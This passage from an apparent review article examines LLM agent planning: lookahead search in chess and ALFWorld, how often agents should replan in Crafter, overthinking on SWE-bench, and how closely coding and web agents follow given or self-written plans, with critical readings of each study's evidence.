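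A chess model can play very well by choosing its top-rated move each turn, but looking ahead can make it considerably stronger. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to rate chess moves, using ratings from the chess program Stockfish. When the model played its top-rated move, it reached an estimated Elo rating of 2,923 (higher is stronger). Adding Monte Carlo tree search with 2,000 simulations per move raised this to 3,209.

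Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write a search tree as text, including the values passed back from later positions, without an outside program guiding the search. The model played better as the tree grew, up to the largest size they tested, which had two levels beyond the initial ratings. In one position it first rated a losing move highest, then found the only winning move by searching one step further. The text a model writes before its answer can therefore look ahead and pass values back, two things Wang and colleagues say chain-of-thought lacks. But this model had learned from at least hundreds of thousands of chess searches, and it could not write ordinary English.

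Ordinary reasoning models may make less use of the lookahead they write. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had models play four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns filling any empty cell of a 4 by 9 board. They had GPT-5 turn each of 9,696 pieces of reasoning from 14 models into a tree of the moves the model had considered. The models looked between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 for people, though by a different method.

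Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree. One formula rated only the position right after each candidate move, and another passed values back from the deepest positions in the tree. The first formula predicted every model's choices better. On turns where only one formula was right, it was the first 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

The researchers also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and let the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate effects, the choice changed on 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

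This supports Wang and colleagues' view more directly than their own experiments do. However, deleting the deeper analysis might change little even if the model had relied on it, because a paragraph about the move itself may already state a verdict, such as that the move wins, that the model reached by looking further ahead. The study also covers only one game, and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, won more often at a higher reasoning effort, where it considered more moves.

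### Agents that learn consequences in training

Reinforcement learning gives an agent another way to account for the future. If the reward comes only when a task succeeds, training strengthens early actions that tend to lead to success, including ones that look unpromising at first. The agent can then act one step at a time without simulating future steps.

In Wang and colleagues' results on 200 tasks from the household game ALFWorld, plain ReAct succeeded 61.3% of the time, ReAct with beam search 66.7%, and ReAct with FLARE 77.8%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting scored 77.4%, less than one task behind FLARE. In comparing the methods, they credit the trained policy with "partial" lookahead and value propagation, which seems to conflict with the claim that reinforcement learning can't overcome the limits of step-by-step reasoning.

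Later training methods have far exceeded both scores. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 14.8% to 77.6% on ALFWorld, and in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) a newer method raised the same model to 96.1%. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 90.1%. Such agents can work one step at a time. In *TIGPO* (2026), for example, the model receives only the two most recent steps, writes its reasoning and takes a single action.

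*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) warns that published ALFWorld results differ in their models, training budgets and test tasks, so these scores don't show that training works better than search. The trained agents had also practised on ALFWorld, whereas FLARE needs no training. Still, a success rate of 96% shows that an agent can handle long tasks of a familiar kind without searching before each action. Lookahead is more useful for unfamiliar tasks, provided the agent can simulate them.

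### When simulation helps

A perfect simulator does little to help an agent that uses it badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, controlling a robot arm and playing Sokoban. Average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-5's average rose from 47% to 48%, and GPT-4o's fell from 40% to 36%.

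Some models rarely used the simulator, including GPT-5, which tried it on only 21% of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it on nearly all tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Agents often repeated actions, kept replanning without making progress or misread what the simulation showed. Requiring them to simulate before acting lowered success further. In FLARE, by contrast, a program decides what to simulate, averages the scores and picks the best action, so the model has fewer chances to ignore or misread the results. This fits Wang and colleagues' claim that an agent needs both a view of the future and a way to pass the values of future outcomes back to its present choice.

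Most real tasks have no exact simulator, so the language model has to predict what each action will do. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) found in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* that this kind of lookahead can hurt performance when the model lacks information about its surroundings. Their agent writes down short facts after each attempt, such as where an object is or which action failed, and uses them to predict outcomes in later attempts.

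The researchers gave each agent 300 steps in three ALFWorld environments and added up its rewards. ReAct earned between 12.5 and 12.8, while Tree of Thoughts, which searched without learned facts, earned between 1.0 and 5.2. The agent with both learned facts and lookahead earned between 19.5 and 22.9. Without lookahead, it earned between 4.7 and 15.5. Combining learned facts with lookahead seems to matter, although the full agent's results varied widely between runs.

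The benefit of looking ahead also depends on the model. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) compares ReAct with several methods that predict the results of actions, including ITP-I and WorldEvolver, on ALFWorld. With Gemma 4 26B, ITP-I succeeded on 32.8% of tasks at the first attempt, ReAct on 20.1% and WorldEvolver on 16.4%. With Qwen3.5-9B, the order of the three reversed, with WorldEvolver at 24.6%, ReAct at 14.9% and ITP-I at 6.7%.

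## How often an agent should stop to plan

FLARE runs a new search before every action, and a ReAct agent can write a thought before each one. But a plan from ten steps ago may still be good, and making a new one uses tokens and may send the agent in a different direction. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning When to Plan* that a language model playing two games did best when it planned every few steps. They also trained a much smaller model to choose when to plan.

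### When a new plan pays

The agent is a single language model that sees the recent history of the game and its own current plan. At each step it writes either an action alone or a new plan followed by an action. A new plan replaces the old one in the text the model sees. The plans are short pieces of advice, such as to go east to fight a skeleton and then collect iron.

Let cₜ be the information the agent has at step t, pₜ₋₁ its existing plan and pₜ a new one. V(cₜ, p) is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts with plan p. The benefit of planning again is

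A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)],

where E is the average over the new plans the model might write. The benefit can be negative, since a new plan may be worse than the old one. The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. The latency cost is the price of delay, which matters for a robot but is zero in a game that waits for the player. The last part is the harm from changing course too often:

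C_noise = k_noise · f_p · (1 − Q̄_p).

Here f_p is how often the agent plans, Q̄_p is the average quality of its plans, and k_noise is a constant that sets how much instability matters.

Suppose an agent is on its way to mine iron and expects a further reward of 4.0. Night falls, and a new plan to build a shelter first would raise the expected reward to 4.3. The plan is 100 tokens long and each token carries a penalty of 0.001, so the token penalty is 0.1. If k_noise is 0.5, the agent plans at one step in four and its plans have an average quality of 0.6, the instability penalty is 0.5 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.05. The total penalty of 0.15 is less than the benefit of 0.3, so the new plan is worthwhile. One step later, with nothing changed, another plan might add only 0.02. If the agent planned at every step, the token penalty for each plan would still be 0.1, and the instability penalty would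 rise to 0.2.

The agent never calculates this formula. Researchers can measure the tokens directly, but of the three costs, instability is more of a hypothesis about why frequent planning might hurt. Any harm from changing course would also lower the agent's reward, so anyone putting numbers into the formula would have to avoid counting it twice.

A new plan tends to help more as the old one goes out of date. A general plan, such as finding shelter, lasts longer than a list of exact moves but gives less guidance. An unexpected event, such as an opponent's move, can make either kind useless at once.

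### Planning every few steps

One of the two games was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures, and can unlock 22 achievements. The agent reads a text description of its surroundings. The other game was a graph search that the researchers designed. The agent moves along the links of a network towards a target, but it can see only the nodes near it, so it often runs into dead ends.

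Paglieri and colleagues first tested Llama 3.3 70B without further training, using 100 random seeds for each game. They told some agents never to plan and others to plan every 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps. In both games, agents did best when they planned at intermediate intervals. In Crafter, where the maximum score is 1, the agent scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step.

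Planning every four steps gave a modest gain, less than one extra achievement per game if the score is read as a share of the 22 achievements. It used about 11,500 tokens, compared with 560 for the agent that never planned. Planning at every step used about 38,800 tokens and lost most of the gain.

The graph search gives some support to the idea of instability. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often an agent returned to the node it was on two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most and reached the target less often than agents that planned less frequently. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. A plan apparently kept the agent on course as long as the agent did not keep rewriting it. But frequent planning also makes the text longer, which could distract the model from the latest observation.

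The paper describes the advantage of intermediate frequencies as a consistent trend across models and games, but its results for other models fit that trend less well. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in Crafter as it planned more often. In the graph search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. In Crafter, planning at every step clearly hurt Gemini, partly because it sometimes confused the tag for a plan with the tags it had learned for its own reasoning. The best frequency evidently depends on the model as well as the task, and for some combinations it is close to zero.

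Instead of following a fixed schedule, a model can decide when to plan. Paglieri and colleagues tried instructions such as "plan only when necessary", but the models often planned at every step or not at all, so the researchers turned to training.

### Teaching an agent when to plan

The training had two stages. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B played 1,024 games of Crafter, making a plan every 2 to 12 steps, with the interval varying from game to game. Sixteen prompts produced different kinds of plan, from immediate subgoals to overall strategy. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B then learned to imitate these games. One version learned both the plans and the actions from the games, while another learned only the actions.

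In the second stage, the 8B models played Crafter themselves and learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers first penalized frequent planning, long responses and invalid actions, but agents often stopped planning. The researchers then removed these penalties and let the agents learn from the game's rewards how often to plan. Some models went straight to this stage without imitating any games.

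| Training of the 8B model | Planning | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Imitation only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Both stages | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The planning agent did much better when it had example plans to imitate. Without them, it did worse than the agent that never planned and wrote about 20 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already shows, so a model that starts out planning badly may have little good planning to strengthen.

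The fully trained 8B model slightly outscored the best untrained 70B agent, 0.387 to 0.379, while using 85% fewer tokens. The paper presents this as evidence that learned planning can be more effective than a larger model. But only the 8B model had been trained on Crafter, so the comparison is weak evidence about planning in particular.

The comparison between the two 8B models trained in both stages is more informative, since only one of them could plan, but it probably overstates the value of planning. The teacher used a plan to choose its actions, and the model trained only on those actions had to copy them without seeing the reasons, which made them harder to predict. A fairer comparison would use a model trained to imitate a teacher that never planned.

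The experiment also leaves out a trained agent that plans on a fixed schedule, say every four steps. Such an agent might have done just as well, so the results show that training with plans helped, but they don't show that letting the agent choose when to plan helped. There is some indirect evidence that the agent chose sensibly. GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, classified 20% of the agent's plans as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as replaced for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. Before reinforcement learning, these figures were 16% and 35%.

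### Plans from a person, and plans left unwritten

None of the trained agents collected a diamond, the last step towards completing Crafter, when playing alone. The agent trained in both stages collected one when a person wrote its plans. The person told it to look for iron in the east, then to find a place where it could put a crafting table and a furnace close together, and finally to make an iron pickaxe and go east for the diamond. In another game, a person's plan led the agent into a cave, where it sealed itself in with a stone block to survive the night. The researchers had never seen an agent do this by itself.

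The winning game took about 20 attempts, so it shows what the agent could do with help more than what it would do reliably. The person helping also watched the game and decided when the agent needed a new plan. Still, the best of 100 games without help did not get as far, which suggests that the agent could carry out a longer strategy than it could devise. Agents that had not gone through both stages followed a person's plans less reliably and made more mistakes in combat.

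The agent still made some mistakes when carrying out good plans. In one game, it correctly wrote that it needed iron and a furnace to make a pickaxe. It collected the iron, then tried to make the pickaxe without checking that a furnace was within reach.

In separate training runs, Paglieri and colleagues also penalized planning by either 0.001 or 0.005 of reward per token. The agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. They suggest that agents with enough practice absorb the planning into their weights and so plan implicitly. But they did not look inside the network, and the agents may simply have learned habits that work in Crafter. In either case, written plans seem to matter more while an agent is learning than after it has become proficient. Paglieri and colleagues would still keep the written plans, because people can use them to direct the agent.

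### Reasoning that lasts several turns

*When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of skipping reasoning. It examined how long a piece of reasoning stays useful to agents that reason before each action. The researchers took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, kept the reasoning up to a certain turn and deleted the rest. The model then chose each later action four more times. Some reasoning was enough for only the next action, while some supported the right choices for several turns.

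Generating every action again is slow, so they found a cheaper test. For an action a made up of M tokens, and the text h that comes before it, they calculated the average log-probability that the model gives to the action's tokens:

ℓ(a | h) = (1/M) Σₘ log π(aₘ | h, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

An agent probably didn't need its reasoning at a given turn if deleting it barely lowers ℓ for that turn's action and every later one. A program applies this test from the second turn onward and deletes any reasoning that appears unnecessary. The model first trains on the shortened runs, then goes through reinforcement learning, which also teaches it to skip reasoning at turns where it is unnecessary by this test.

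The table compares this with the same two training stages without the deletions. ScienceWorld has science tasks in a simulated world, AppWorld has tasks that use phone-style apps, and DeepSearch has questions that require searching for facts.

| Task | Success, ordinary training | Reasoning tokens | Success, trained to skip | Reasoning tokens | Turns without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 2,073 | 73.3% | 1,403 | 70% |
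| WebShop | 52.0% | 2,702 | 53.4% | 535 | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 3,545 | 65.1% | 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 2,163 | 35.0% | 822 | 6% |

The agents succeeded about as often while using 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens. In DeepSearch, the reduction came almost entirely from shorter reasoning, since the agent still reasoned at 94% of turns. Each search brings in new information, which may be why the agent could seldom rely on its earlier reasoning alone.

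These agents did not succeed more often when they skipped reasoning, so frequent reasoning does not seem to have made them unstable. For an agent that has trained on its task, most of the extra reasoning seems wasteful but harmless. Reasoning about the next action may also be less disruptive than rewriting the whole plan, which is what the agents in Crafter did.

### Reasoning in place of looking

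Reasoning can do more damage when an agent relies on it instead of checking the environment. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking as trusting one's own predictions about the environment and failing to seek or use real feedback. The study covers about 3,900 attempts by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which the agent has to find and fix the fault in the code.

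Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each attempt without knowing whether it had succeeded and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. Its instructions described three patterns of overthinking, in which an agent plans at length but hardly acts, issues a series of actions without waiting for the result of the first, or ends the task without checking its work. In two examples from the instructions, an agent that declares a problem fixed without applying the fix scores 10, while one that repeatedly applies the same failed fix scores 0 because it waits for each result. The score therefore measures how much an agent relies on feedback from its environment, and a low score doesn't mean that the agent reasoned well. Four experts scored 20 of the attempts by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

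Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point of overthinking went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others. These figures don't show how much harm overthinking causes, because smaller models tended to score higher and would probably have solved fewer problems anyway. An agent that stops before applying its fix also gets a high score and fails for the same reason, so some of the correlation is built into the measure.

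The practical test used OpenAI's o1, which has a setting for how much effort it puts into reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues compared single attempts with a method that makes several cheap attempts and keeps the one with the lowest overthinking score:

| Method | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |
| One attempt, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two attempts, low effort, keeping the lower score | 27.3% | $800 |
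| Three attempts, low effort, keeping the lowest score | 30.3% | $1,200 |

Picking one of the low-compute attempts at random would solve about 21% on average, no matter how many there were. The improvement to 27.3% therefore shows that the score helps identify bad attempts, even if it gives little information about why they are bad.

Other results from the same paper make it doubtful that long reasoning was to blame. At high effort, o1 reasoned more than at low effort but had a slightly lower average overthinking score, 2.4 against 2.8. The format in which it issued its actions mattered far more. When o1 at high effort used its built-in format for calling tools, unlike in the test above, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Many of the earlier failures may have come from an unfamiliar format. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that this explains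 the whole gain, because the same change raised o1's result only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of tool use.

*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie et al., 2025) describes reasoning models that wrote out a series of actions with imagined results instead of getting the real ones. On a test of calling tools correctly, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 16%, which the paper attributes to made-up data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86%, so the problem did not affect all reasoning models.

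Zhou and colleagues also removed the thoughts from ReAct agents. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 94.5% to 83.6% on household tasks but rose from 70.9% to 87.3% in the online shop. Each setting had only 55 tasks, so the changes amount to six and nine tasks. The results fit the researchers' view that thoughts help an agent keep track of a long household task but add little when it has to pick a product that matches a description.

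### When thinking replaces a tool

Reasoning can lead an agent to skip a tool it needs, as cases from 2026 show. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one copy of Qwen3-8B directs others that search the web, run code and read files. They compared how the system behaved with the director's thinking on and off.

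In one case, the director with thinking worked out a calculation in its own text instead of using the coding tool, and confidently gave a wrong answer. Without thinking, it sent the calculation to the tool and got it right. In another case, the director with thinking concluded that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it. Thinking could also spoil a search. In one search, the director had a strong prior about part of the question and looked for confirmation of it, whereas without thinking it sent a plain query and found the answer at once.

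Żywot and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how common they were. Overall, switching on thinking for the director raised accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a set of questions that often require tools, and from 20% to 55% on AIME mathematics problems. The average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1. On AIME it fell to zero while accuracy nearly tripled, so fewer tool calls do not necessarily mean worse performance. Thinking also sometimes improved tool use. When asked about a line in a video, the director without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it identified that the tool did not exist and found the line with one web search.

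The effect of thinking also depended on which part of the system did it. The director's thinking added only 0.6 seconds to an average question, because it saved steps later. When only the copies that used the tools did the thinking, each question took 6.1 seconds longer and accuracy changed much less.

### Newer reasoning models

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer models on 125 puzzles that an agent solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one puzzle, the agent has to move a sofa round a corner, and if the next screenshot shows the sofa stuck, the agent must move it back and turn it. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles. An agent that trusts its own predictions over the screenshots should do badly here, and one might expect more reasoning to make it do worse.

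Most of the models tested succeeded more often when they reasoned more. Moving from the lowest to the highest effort setting raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 67.2% to 83.2%, GPT-6 Sol's from 28.8% to 52.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 29.6% to 74.4%. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost nothing, staying between 30% and 34% at every setting. If the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models still overthink, the harm on these tasks was no greater than the benefit of more reasoning.

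Some models reason far more efficiently than others. GPT-6 Astra, run at medium effort like most of the models, used an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt and solved 74.1% of the puzzles. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has no medium setting, so it ran at high effort. It used an average of 24,015 tokens and solved 32.0%. Astra also reasoned 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest. Across ten models, those that shifted more of their reasoning to hard puzzles tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.82). This resembles the selective planning that Paglieri and colleagues had to train for, though stronger models may simply be better at telling which puzzles are hard.

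The open-weight models still showed something close to overthinking. Ding and colleagues examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models, whose full reasoning they could read. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each attempt, and a researcher who checked 50 of them agreed with 92% of the labels. In 68% of the attempts, the mistaken belief behind the failure appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned that belief in 89% of the attempts but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. In 74%, they reported details that were not on the screen but seemed to support the belief.

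In 58 attempts, a model worked out the right solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its first belief. In one puzzle, the model had to predict where a falling block would land. It calculated the correct cell, then submitted its original choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

These percentages cover only failures. An agent that corrected its mistake in time would usually have succeeded and been left out, so the percentages don't measure how often reasoning corrects an error. Invented details were more common in longer reasoning (85% in the longest quarter of attempts, 58% in the shortest), but difficult puzzles could cause both long reasoning and invented details.

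Ding and colleagues could not read the full reasoning of the three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but they classified the causes of 380 of those models' failures. The most common cause, in 57% of cases, was misreading the screen. Even on puzzles that gave the agents feedback after every action, in the form of a new screenshot, misreading the screen caused 85 of 129 failures.

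## Whether agents carry out the plans they are given or write

The instructions for many coding agents include a plan: find the fault, write a test that shows it, fix the code and check the fix. A ReAct loop doesn't force the agent to follow this plan, because the model chooses each action based on everything in its context, and the plan is only part of that. In 2026 several groups compared agents' plans with their actions and found that the agents often skipped or reordered steps. A plan could raise success even when the agent followed it loosely, but some agents failed because they followed a plan that didn't suit the problem.

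### One job, eight sets of instructions

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied the plan and kept the rest of the agent the same. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter model specialised in coding. Most runs were on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults that Cuadron and colleagues had used to study overthinking.

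The standard plan has four stages:

- Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
- Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the fault.
- Patch: edit the code.
- Validation: run new tests on the edited code.

The other seven settings removed this plan, changed it or repeated it:

| Instructions | Success compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Lower for every model, especially the two DeepSeek models |
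| No reproduction stage | Lower for every model |
| No validation stage | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Little benefit, and some harm to models that don't usually do this |
| Summary of the changes added at the end | Almost unchanged, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Somewhat lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
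| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for every model |

Overall, agents did worse with a plan that left out an important stage than with no plan. With no plan, for example, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small sometimes reproduced the fault on their own. When the plan listed the other three stages but not reproduction, they reproduced the fault less often, apparently because they treated the omission as guidance, and they solved fewer problems.

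DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence about planning. When the plan left out the reproduction stage, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, which often ended the attempt. It did the same in 413 runs when the plan included writing a summary at the end. Writing a final summary is unlikely to make a fault harder to fix, so the changes in instructions probably affected the model in ways that had little to do with the plan's content.

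Chance also affected the results. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found statistically significant differences between identical set-ups. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times on 401 of the 497 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 on only 287. The main findings held when the researchers kept only the problems with consistent outcomes, but one small gain disappeared. Patching before reproduction had raised DeepSeek-V3's total from 191 problems to 196, but on the consistent problems its success rate fell from 38.3% to 38.0%.

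### Scoring how closely a run follows its plan

To measure compliance, a program labels every action with a stage. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's. Let Φ be the set of stages in the plan and S the set of stages that appear in the run. The score combines three fractions:

coverage = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|

order = (largest number of planned stages that first appear in the right order) / |Φ|

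fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage falls when the agent skips a stage, and fidelity falls when it adds one. The agent can return to a stage any number of times without penalty, because only the first appearance counts towards order.

In one example from the paper, the agent wrote tests for the fault before it had read the code. The plan's four stages, in order, were navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, and they first appeared at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these stages are in the planned order, such as those at steps 1, 8 and 10, so the order score is 3/4. Every stage appeared, so coverage is 1. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is also 1 and compliance is (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91, although the run did not fix the fault.

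In another example, the agent read some files, edited the code and submitted its work without any tests. Its coverage and order scores are both 1/2, which gives a compliance of about 0.63. Skipping a stage therefore lowers compliance more than doing it at the wrong time, because it reduces two of the three fractions.

Agents also lose points for some good practice. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, a step the standard plan doesn't include. Liu and colleagues consider this useful, but one added stage lowers fidelity to 4/5, so an otherwise perfect run scores about 0.93. They concluded that the standard plan was incomplete.

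For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that solved the problem tended to follow the plan more closely. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear relation between compliance and success. GPT-5 mini's failed runs complied slightly more than its successful ones, though the difference could easily be chance. This is probably because GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy problems and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, where it was also more likely to fail. A correlation between compliance and success can therefore be misleading in either direction, and experiments that change the plan are better evidence.

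### Habits from training

A high score doesn't show that the agent is following the written plan, because it may be doing what it would have done anyway. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard stages in order. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often left out reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly read some files and went straight to the patch.

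Training on software tasks makes certain sequences of actions likely. A written plan changes these probabilities, but each step also depends on the model's trained habits, error messages, file contents and the model's own earlier thoughts. The plan's effect is hard to distinguish from habit unless the plan asks for something unusual. When told to patch the code before reproducing the fault, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 often went from reading to patching, as the new plan required, but this was already its habit. Whether a model followed the reordered plan therefore depended a good deal on how it worked without one.

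The DeepSeek models followed the standard plan less closely than Devstral-small did, but their performance dropped more when it was removed. Without the plan, their runs were shorter and they tended to settle on a patch too early. Having the plan apparently made them do more work before submitting, even though they only partly followed it.

However, without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 problems that it had failed with the standard plan. Most of these differences were due to chance, but between 4 and 16 per model were consistent. In the cases the researchers read, the plan had led the model to write a test that reproduced the fault incorrectly, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may have remembered the fix from its training data, since the projects in SWE-bench Verified are public.

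Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection designed to overlap less with training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort going back and forth between reading and patching, often without reaching validation. But the comparison covers only 31 problems, chosen because at least one of the models could solve them, and it can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. The researchers recommend training models to follow whatever plan they receive instead of a fixed workflow. The Crafter experiments give this idea some support, since agents trained with plans followed a person's plans more reliably than the others did.

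### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents keep to a plan better when they write it themselves. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with tasks from ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two collections of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena.

They compared three kinds of agent. One is an ordinary ReAct agent with no separate plan. Another writes a plan, which then stays in the context of the same ReAct loop. In the last, the model names the kind of plan it wants, and software runs the task in that way. The model can choose from four kinds:

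- A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps that the agent carries out without changes.
- A sequential plan proceeds one step at a time, and the agent may revise the rest after each result.
- A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals, which a coordinating model hands to separate workers.
- A search plan consists of up to four alternative plans. The agent carries out each one from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt.

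For the ReAct agents with a plan, a program checked whether the actions matched every step of the plan in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models:

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
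| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three collections, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.

Some decline with length is expected because a longer plan has more steps to miss. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed every step in 39% of its plans of four or five steps. If it followed each step with the same probability p, then p is about 0.81. The formula pⁿ, where n is the number of steps, then predicts about 26% for plans of six or seven steps and 15% for eight to ten. The actual figures were 31% and 10%, so a constant rate of missed steps explains most of the decline on Mind2Web. In ALFWorld the decline was often steeper, especially for Gemma, which fell from 50% to 5% between the first two length groups.

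On ALFWorld, the agents kept 31% to 49% of sequential plans but at most 11% of hierarchical ones. Oota and colleagues conclude that a ReAct loop is particularly bad at preserving plans with several levels. But the hierarchical plans were also longer, with nine or ten steps on average compared with four or five for the sequential ones, which could account for much of the difference.

Judging whether a run has kept to its plan is also hard. Two people judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34). The percentages in the table are therefore rough.

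A more serious problem is that the test counts sensible changes as failures. By definition, an agent can revise a sequential plan after each result, and about 80% or more of DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans were sequential. Its agents kept the original order in 31% of them. But an ALFWorld agent often has to guess where an object is before looking. If the plan is to take a mug from the countertop and the mug is in a cupboard, the agent should abandon that step. The results show that a declared plan poorly predicts what a ReAct agent will do, but they don't show how many of the departures were mistakes.

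### What enforcement adds

When software ran the plans, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are for DeepSeek-V4, and both compare a ReAct agent that has a plan with the most successful of the four kinds of enforced plan. Oota and colleagues identified the best kind by running all four on every task. An agent that has to choose for itself does less well. The table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates in per cent, including a control in which ReAct had three attempts at each task:

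| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| ReAct with a written plan | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 3.8 |
| Enforced plan, model chooses the kind | 72.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 5.1 |
| Enforced plan, best kind | 91.8 | 44.2 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| ReAct three times, judge picks one | 52.6 | 41.0 | 45.2 | 5.9 |
| ReAct three times, any success counts | 60.0 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 7.7 |

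A written plan by itself made little difference to a ReAct agent, and on two of the four collections the agent did slightly worse with one. Part of the rise from 36.0% to 44.2% on SWE-bench therefore comes from using a baseline agent with a plan, which may have lowered its score. Compared with plain ReAct, the gain is about six points, and giving ReAct three attempts and a judge produces nearly half of that gain.

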